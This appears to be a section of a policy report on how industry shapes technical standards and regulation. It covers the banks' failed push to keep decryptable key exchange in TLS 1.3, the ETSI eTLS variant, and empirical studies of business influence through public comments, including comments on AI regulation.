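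The new proposal would abolish internal models for setting capital against loans. The large banks would lose little, because the standardised approach usually gave the higher requirement, which was the one they had to meet. The regulators put the banks' requirement at $858 billion under that approach and $764 billion under the models.

Banks would still assess some risks themselves. A corporate loan would get a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own rating system classed the borrower as "investment grade". On a loan of 100 million, the lower weight would reduce the required capital from 8 million to 5.2 million. The 2023 version had also required the borrower to be a listed company or closely tied to one, which excluded many sound private businesses. The proposal includes two useful checks. The bank would have to use the same ratings in its business decisions, so if it overrated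 a borrower to save capital, it would also mislead its own lending staff. It would also have to have the system independently validated every year, partly by comparing its ratings with outside information.

Banks could also keep their models for market risk. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would replace value-at-risk with a measure of the average loss on the worst days, which addresses a known fault. But Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the United States would not apply the 72.5% floor to these models. A bank whose trading model was too optimistic would therefore lack that backstop.

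The comment period closed on 18 June. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December that she expected the rules to be final soon, but gave no date.

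## The internet encryption standard TLS 1.3

American banks also asked for an exception in an encryption standard, and this time they lost. Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts traffic between, for example, a browser and a bank's website. It lets the two sides agree on a secret key over a line that others may be watching, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right server.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standard, has no corporate members and takes no formal votes. Anyone can join a working group's public mailing list, where people speak as individuals, and the group's chairs judge whether there is rough consensus. At meetings, the chairs sometimes ask attendees to hum for or against a proposal.

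Work on version 1.3 began in 2013. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance that year were one motive, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* (2018).

### Why a stolen key can unlock old traffic

TLS 1.2 and earlier versions offered a method called RSA key exchange, which course slides from Stanford set out. In simplified form:

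1. The server sends the browser its public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that server.
2. The browser picks a secret number, encrypts it with the public key and sends it.
3. The server decrypts the number with its private key, which it may keep for years.
4. Both sides use the number to compute the key for that session.

Suppose a spy records a customer's session in 2016 but can't read it. If the spy steals the server's private key in 2019, they can decrypt the message from step 2, compute the session key and read the recording. They can use the same private key to read every other session they recorded.

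In a protocol with forward secrecy, someone who steals the server's long-term key can't use it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. TLS 1.3 gets this property from ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, a method in which the shared secret never crosses the network.

A toy version of the key exchange uses two public numbers, 5 and 23. The browser picks a private number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The browser then computes the remainder of 19⁶, the server computes the remainder of 8¹⁵, and both get 2, their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees only 8 and 19, and with numbers hundreds of digits long, working back to the private numbers is meant to be impractical. Both sides then delete their private numbers. The server's long-term key only signs the exchange, so someone who stole it could impersonate the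 server but not decrypt previously recorded traffic.

### The banks' request

BITS was the technology policy division of the Financial Services Roundtable, a US trade association. On 22 September 2016 its programme manager, Andrew Kennedy, wrote to the TLS working group on behalf of about 100 of the 150 largest American financial companies. *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (Kennedy 2016) objected to the removal of RSA key exchange and asked the group to delay Last Call, the final round of comments, until it had adopted a workable solution.

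The banks had given copies of their servers' private keys to monitoring devices inside their own networks so that the devices could decrypt copies of the traffic and look for fraud, malware and stolen data. Staff also used the decrypted traffic to trace failed transactions through many layers of equipment. Neither use is possible with keys that both sides delete.

Some of the monitoring had a legal basis. Banks must store certain employees' communications, such as those of brokers, in a form that investigators can read. A bank can fire an employee who gets around the controls, but Kennedy pointed out that it would still be liable for the missing record.

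Kennedy also explained why the banks disliked the alternatives. Monitoring software on every computer is harder to maintain than a few devices on the network, and a dishonest employee could tamper with it. Exporting each session's key would be difficult on a busy server. A proxy, which decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, adds delay and another point of failure. The US National Security Agency later gave independent support to this last objection, warning that an attacker who abuses such a proxy could issue certificates that the network's computers would trust (quoted in Schneier, 2019, *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection*).

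### "My view concerning your request: no"

Kenny Paterson, an academic cryptographer, replied that the group was trying to build a more secure internet. In a message reproduced in Team Mango's *TLS 1.3*, he also told Kennedy that the request was late. The group was on its fifteenth draft and had removed RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier. The IETF's slides for a March 2014 meeting, titled *TLS 1.3*, already listed "No more static RSA" among the basic assumptions.

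Others answered in the same thread. Ladd (2016) told Kennedy, "don't pretend your problems are our problems." Dan Brown of BlackBerry asked whether weakening encryption to catch dishonest insiders would expose the banks to rarer but larger insider attacks (Brown, 2016). Rich Salz, of the content delivery company Akamai, said that nothing had stopped the banks from joining the mailing list. He considered their debugging problems trivial compared with the mass surveillance of almost everyone's traffic.

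Kennedy answered that BITS was not there "hat-in-hand" to ask for RSA's return. He wanted the group to recognise that companies also use TLS on private networks, and that the group was removing an option without an adequate replacement. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla, the standard's editor, gave the most useful reply. He asked Kennedy to describe what the banks needed without assuming any particular protocol (Rescorla, 2016).

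Ackermann (2016), an engineer at a health insurer outside the banking coalition, shared the banks' concern. But Stephen Farrell, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, thought it wrong to put the people debugging networks ahead of perhaps a million times as many users. Nalini Elkins (2016) compared TLS 1.3 to bolting a car's bonnet shut, which stops thieves from stealing the engine but also keeps the mechanic out.

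### Two compromises

*TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (Fenter and Witty, 2016), presented at an IETF meeting in November 2016, gave two reasons why the banks couldn't stay with TLS 1.2. The first was that regulators tend to apply internet standards inside companies, so the old version would not last. The second was that vendors would build a monitoring product only around an IETF standard.

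In July 2017, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first compromise, in which servers inside a company's network would reuse one private number for many sessions. In the toy example, the server would keep 15 and give a copy to the monitoring device, which could then compute the secret from the browser's 8. Connections over the public internet would still use fresh numbers. Green and colleagues called the change a "deliberate weakening" of some security properties, since anyone who stole the number could read every session that had used it.

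Fenter, Green and colleagues presented their proposal to the working group in Prague as a way to limit harm. *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations* (2017) argued that companies might otherwise avoid TLS 1.3 or adopt worse workarounds. It also argued that a central system that replaced keys regularly would be safer than current practice, because companies already shared RSA keys for long periods. A NIST centre planned to build a demonstration.

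Opponents called the proposal wiretapping, which the IETF has a policy against supporting. Bray (2017) calls the dispute ferocious in *TLS 1.3 Wiretapping*. Fenter and colleagues replied that the IETF defines wiretapping as happening without either side's knowledge, whereas here the server takes part willingly. They read the policy correctly, but the user at the other end might still know nothing about it. According to Russ Housley (2017), who co-wrote the proposal, the room was evenly split when the chairs asked for a hum on whether to work on the problem at all.

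A second proposal, *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017), was meant to address the objection about consent. It allowed a third party to read a session only if both the client and the server agreed.

The group discussed the proposal in London on 19 March 2018. Ted Lemon warned that governments might force operators to hand over the keys. Farrell asked whether anyone had formally analysed the design, as researchers had done for TLS 1.3, and nobody had. Kathleen Moriarty, an IETF security director, asked whether the option could be limited to connections between servers in a data centre. The proposers said no, because some clients, such as payment terminals in shops, are outside the data centre. That answer undercut the claim that the option was only for data centres. The minutes (IETF, 2018) end with "no consensus to adopt".

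Two days later the working group heard that the IETF had approved TLS 1.3, and the IETF minutes record that "the crowd rejoices". The final text, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018), also known as RFC 8446, came out that August without RSA key exchange or either compromise. The IETF has since replaced the document, but the protocol's use has continued to grow. In January 2026, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) described its use as widespread.

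### The same idea at ETSI

In October 2018, ETSI, the telecommunications standards body that the European Commission left out of its AI request, published a variant of TLS 1.3 called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS. In *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, Belyavsky (2018) quotes two differences between eTLS and TLS 1.3. The server reuses its private number, as Green and colleagues had proposed, and its certificate carries a notice that eTLS is in use.

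| Method | What a thief needs to read old recordings | What the client can notice |
|---|---|---|
| RSA key exchange | The server's long-term private key | That the server chose RSA |
| TLS 1.3 | Session secrets that both sides should have deleted | A new server value each time |
| Green and colleagues' proposal | The reused private number | The same server value on repeated connections |
| Housley and Droms' proposal | A key held for monitoring | A request for its agreement |
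| eTLS | The reused private number | A notice in the certificate, if its software looks for one |

The digital rights group EFF says that BITS took its request to ETSI after the IETF turned it down. The technical overlap makes it very likely that the idea moved between the two bodies, but it is less certain that BITS carried it. ETSI (2018) announced that eTLS "was created by industry, for industry" without naming a company or association. ETSI had also been working on ways to let network equipment read encrypted traffic since at least mid-2017, when the IETF was still debating the first compromise, so supporters were probably working through both bodies at once.

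ETSI made a similar argument to the banks. It said companies that could not inspect TLS 1.3 traffic might block it, forcing users back to older, less secure versions. It also presented the notice in the certificate as a way to show users who could read their data. But an ordinary TLS 1.3 browser would connect to an eTLS server without looking for the notice.

The IETF's security directors objected first to the name eTLS. In August 2017, ETSI had told them it planned to use "TLS" only when referring to IETF standards. In a formal statement of December 2018, the directors asked ETSI to keep that commitment and said that the reused number made eTLS "a qualitatively different protocol". ETSI renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security, the name used in *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019), but kept the design. EFF suggested the name "Extra Terrible Security" and argued that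 a company that controls its own servers could log what it needs there.

According to EFF, ETSI also asked a third body, NIST, to delay new guidelines on TLS 1.3 and to recommend eTLS. NIST published the guidelines in August 2019 and told federal agencies to support TLS 1.3 by January 2024.

There is little public evidence that companies adopted the ETSI variant. *Redefining Network Security* (Rutkowski and Eriksson, 2021), an ETSI white paper, was still promoting it in March 2021. By then testssl.sh, a free tool for checking servers, could already detect the variant and cited its entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. However, a bank could be using it on a private network, where outside scanners would not find it.

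A bank could also reuse a private number without ETSI's help, because an ordinary client would still connect. The IETF's refusal therefore left the practice possible but denied it an endorsement, and with it the vendor support that Fenter and Witty had wanted. One counter-proposal, *draft-dkg-tls-reject-static-dh*, went further and called for clients to detect and reject reused values.

### What made refusal possible

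The lateness of BITS's request explains the working group's first refusal better than its later ones. In 2016 BITS wanted to delay a nearly finished standard, but the two compromises were separate documents that the working group could have adopted without delaying TLS 1.3. The working group considered them over about eight months and still declined.

By then the consensus rule favoured the banks' opponents. The group had already agreed to remove RSA key exchange, so the banks needed consensus for something new, while their opponents only had to prevent it. An evenly split room in Prague was enough to do so, whereas a majority vote there could have gone either way. Arriving late hurt the banks mainly because the same rule would have helped them block the removal in early 2014.

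Having forward secrecy as a stated goal also helped. A session either has it or lacks it, so Green and colleagues had to acknowledge that their proposal gave it up. There is no similar test for what is lost when a lobbyist asks NIST to loosen a word such as "reasonable."

Individual membership probably mattered less than it seems. BITS spoke for about 100 companies but was only one participant on the list, whereas ETSI's members are more than 850 organisations. But company employees, including Salz of Akamai and Rescorla of Mozilla, were prominent among the defenders of forward secrecy. Their employers had different needs from the banks'. A content delivery company decrypts traffic on its own servers, and a browser maker wants users to trust every connection. This fits Young's finding on bank rules that lobbying campaigns depend heavily on whether businesses disagree. The companies were not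 all on one side either, since Ralph Droms had moved to Google by the time of the London meeting.

Independent cryptographers were divided as well. Paterson and Farrell opposed the banks, but Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University was the lead author of the first compromise, and Hugo Krawczyk had suggested its central idea. Researchers probably had more effect through the formal analysis of TLS 1.3, which had found an unexpected attack on the tenth draft. That discovery gave the group good reason to distrust a design that nobody had analysed.

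It is harder to show that the public archive changed the outcome. The archive let critics answer Kennedy point by point, and Farrell used the mailing list before the Prague meeting to collect rebuttals to the "wiretapping draft". Supporters could organise in the same way. Readers could also see how dismissive some replies were. CircleID's *Humming an Open Internet Demise in London* (2018) summed up the attitude of the IETF's "activists" as "not our problem".

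The archive does not show who paid whom. Green, Droms and Housley listed consulting firms as their affiliations on the first compromise proposal and named no clients. A fourth author worked for Venafi, which sold software for the key management that the proposal would have required. The heading listed Steve Fenter, who had presented the companies' case in 2016, without an employer.

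## What studies of comments and expert interviews show

The outcome of a single case such as TLS 1.3 can depend on which engineers happened to join a mailing list. Political scientists have tried to reduce the influence of such chance events by studying many American regulations at once. Most of their evidence comes from notice and comment, the usual procedure for binding federal rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone and must consider them before issuing the final version. Researchers can then compare the proposed and final rules with the comments.

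### The business advantage

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it made up a larger share of the commenters.

Studies of this kind usually code each comment by the direction the commenter wanted, such as more or less regulation, and check whether the final rule moved that way. This makes hundreds of comments comparable, but the measure is coarse because a rule can become less strict overall and still gain one strict new requirement.

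Business influence also depends on which other institutions are paying attention. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the President did not.

Outside the comment period, interest groups also lobby the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews many rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

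Coalitions seem to help groups influence agencies. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed, found that agencies respond especially to coalitions that represent different kinds of organisation. An association may therefore gain more influence by persuading a hospital and a charity to sign its letter than by adding two organisations similar to itself.

### One duty at a time

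Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, looked at individual duties instead of whole rules, using 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Software extracted each duty from the proposed and final texts and matched comments to it, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed duties. The EPA revised 69% of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within a single rulemaking, however, the difference could have been due to chance. The EPA might have reworked the most debated rules anyway. Most revisions were to duties that nobody had commented on, and the EPA changed duties that commenters opposed about as often as duties they supported.

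These results make it hard to believe that comments drive most changes. The Yackees could still be right, because a few comments could decide the clauses that matter most to business. Fan and Yao also could not separate companies from charities, because their data distinguished only between organisations and individuals, and only roughly.

For anyone comparing drafts, the study's most useful finding is that software measuring the similarity of wording can miss changes that would alter what a regulated company does. The software classed 58 of 116 much-discussed duties as merely edited, but human readers put the number at 15. For instance, changing "shall" to "should" turns a requirement into a recommendation but leaves the sentence almost identical.

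Researchers who count accepted requests may make the opposite mistake and treat small edits as victories. In a hypothetical case, a trade association sends an agency 20 requests about a draft standard.

| Kind of request | Made | Accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a term or cross-reference | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| Change what a developer must do | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| All requests | 20 | 13 | 65% |

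The association could truthfully tell its members that it won 65% of its requests, although it won only one of the six that affect developers' duties. But if that one request removed the deadline for testing a model, it may matter more than the other 12 accepted requests combined, so researchers need to read the accepted requests as well as count them.

### Wearing out the other side

A company can also gain influence by making the process too expensive for its opponents. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) calls this "information capture" and defines it as using excessive information, and the cost of dealing with it, to gain control over a rule.

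Courts limit the length of legal briefs, but agencies must consider whatever they receive. A well-funded participant therefore has little reason to keep its submission short, and if it leaves something out, it may lose an argument in court later. As the file grows, groups with few experts struggle to read it. They also find it harder to explain to donors why they should fund a dispute over technical details. As a result, some drop out, which leaves the agency with evidence and threats to sue from only one side.

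This can happen without anyone bribing an official, even if officials are determined to resist it and the company doesn't intend it. Groups that give up leave no comments to count, which makes Wagner's theory both worrying and difficult to test.

### Evidence in comments on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea on AI. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) at 10 federal agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Removing comments under two pages, mass-campaign letters and unreadable files left 2,664 comments.

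A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. The researchers sorted 26,540 of these citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and classified the commenters by type. The table shows how many sources each type of commenter cited for every source a company cited, in comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
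|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Companies mostly cited websites, while their trade associations cited far more law and more than twice as many government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest this may reflect a division of labour, in which a company describes its own experience and its association argues in the terms that agencies use.

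Just over half of the commenters checked for self-citation had cited their own organisation's work at least once. Self-citations were very concentrated, and 38 organisations made 55% of them. These were thirteen civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and no type of commenter clearly relied on them more than the others.

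Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Wagner's argument is about volume, and they compared comments of equal length, which removes much of the difference in volume. They also left out extra attachments, where a company might put its technical studies. In addition, a long argument about test statistics can exhaust a small charity even if it cites nothing.

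The "honest brokers" in the title are experts who widen the choices open to officials, while "issue advocates" narrow them. Tran and colleagues classify civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a campaign group can cite many kinds of source for a single conclusion, and the study did not record which policies the comments supported.

The researchers also did not check whether the evidence appeared in the agencies' documents. Their results show what officials received, and they acknowledge that they don't know what effect it had. Future researchers could search the agencies' responses for the same sources, but a match would still be ambiguous, because an official may have read a cited paper before the comment arrived.

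### What the experts described

Interviews can cover meetings and dinners that don't appear in comment files. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, asking which channels of industry influence mattered most. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from civil society, including four in Europe.

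| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or work with researchers and so influence what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
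| Status | Officials defer to technical expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence coverage through sponsorship or contacts | 7 |
| Information overload | Companies send more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay or disrupt the process | 1 |

These numbers measure how often experts named a channel and don't measure how well it works. The researchers showed the experts a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers. They also did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The single mention of overload concerned comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A small team could have read all the comments on the framework's two drafts, so this is a mild example at most.

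The interviews support the concern that a company's internal policy can become the starting point for a standard. Experts gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples of voluntary practices that could set the agenda for regulation. They also said that trade associations can make a position look like an industry consensus, though the largest members may have more say in shaping it. One expert suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying AI standards bodies.

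Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about regulation being weak or never arriving than about large developers using strict rules to keep out competitors.

Later researchers are more alarmed. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Their argument suggests that a company may get what it wants when officials choose a voluntary standard, before anyone starts drafting it.

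### Why cause is hard to show

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, points out that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. The agency may already have agreed with the group. Evidence of what the agency thought beforehand can help distinguish agreement from influence, as it did with NIST's choice of a non-prescriptive framework.

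Private requests are harder to study. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) designed their study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution to cover formal comments as well as contacts before the proposal and after the final rule. They could attempt this because the EPA keeps an index of each rule's file. NIST did not say who attended its small group meetings, so a researcher would have almost nothing to code.

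Letters that agree may also have the same author. About a third of the relevant comments in Fan and Yao's study belonged to groups of near-identical form letters, though counting each group once did not weaken the link between comments and revisions. Software can find copied text, but if a law firm wrote five different letters for five clients, the letters would look independent.

The most serious gap concerns agenda-setting, the channel of influence that experts named most often. If an association gets its preferred wording into the first draft and the wording stays, a comparison of drafts will show no influence. This is one reason Lall, who stressed early access, and Young, who compared lobbying campaigns, could disagree about the same bank rules.

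### Voluntary frameworks and private committees

The findings on federal rules apply only partly to NIST. When an agency proposes a binding rule, a group must usually raise an objection during the comment period to use it in court. Wagner and colleagues explain that this legal threat gives agencies a reason to accept detailed technical criticism. A company generally cannot sue over voluntary guidance, so its comments may have less force. But it can refuse to use the guidance, and the drafters of the EU's code of practice faced that kind of pressure.

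Late changes are easier to make to a voluntary text than to a binding rule. An agency that substantially changes a proposed rule may have to publish it again and take new comments, which gives it a good reason to refuse such changes. NIST's framework is voluntary, so NIST could add ITI's wording on unmeasured risks to the final version without another round of comments.

Legal risk also affects how agencies respond to comments. According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they didn't change the binding text in response. Love thinks agencies cite comments, including many they reject, to build a record they can defend in court. NIST has less need for such a record, so outsiders often have to infer from the drafts why it changed a sentence.

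Private committees differ even more, because a company on Europe's JTC 21 can help write the draft instead of sending a letter to the official who does. Researchers without access to the committee's papers rely on measures such as Corporate Europe Observatory's count of members, which shows who could speak but not what they changed. The IETF is an exception because its archive is public, and a researcher could code its messages much as others have coded federal comments.

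Information capture probably carries over best, because reading drafts and attending meetings costs money whether or not the text is binding. A consumer group with one expert on JTC 21, for example, could not respond carefully to every comment on the draft quality management standard.
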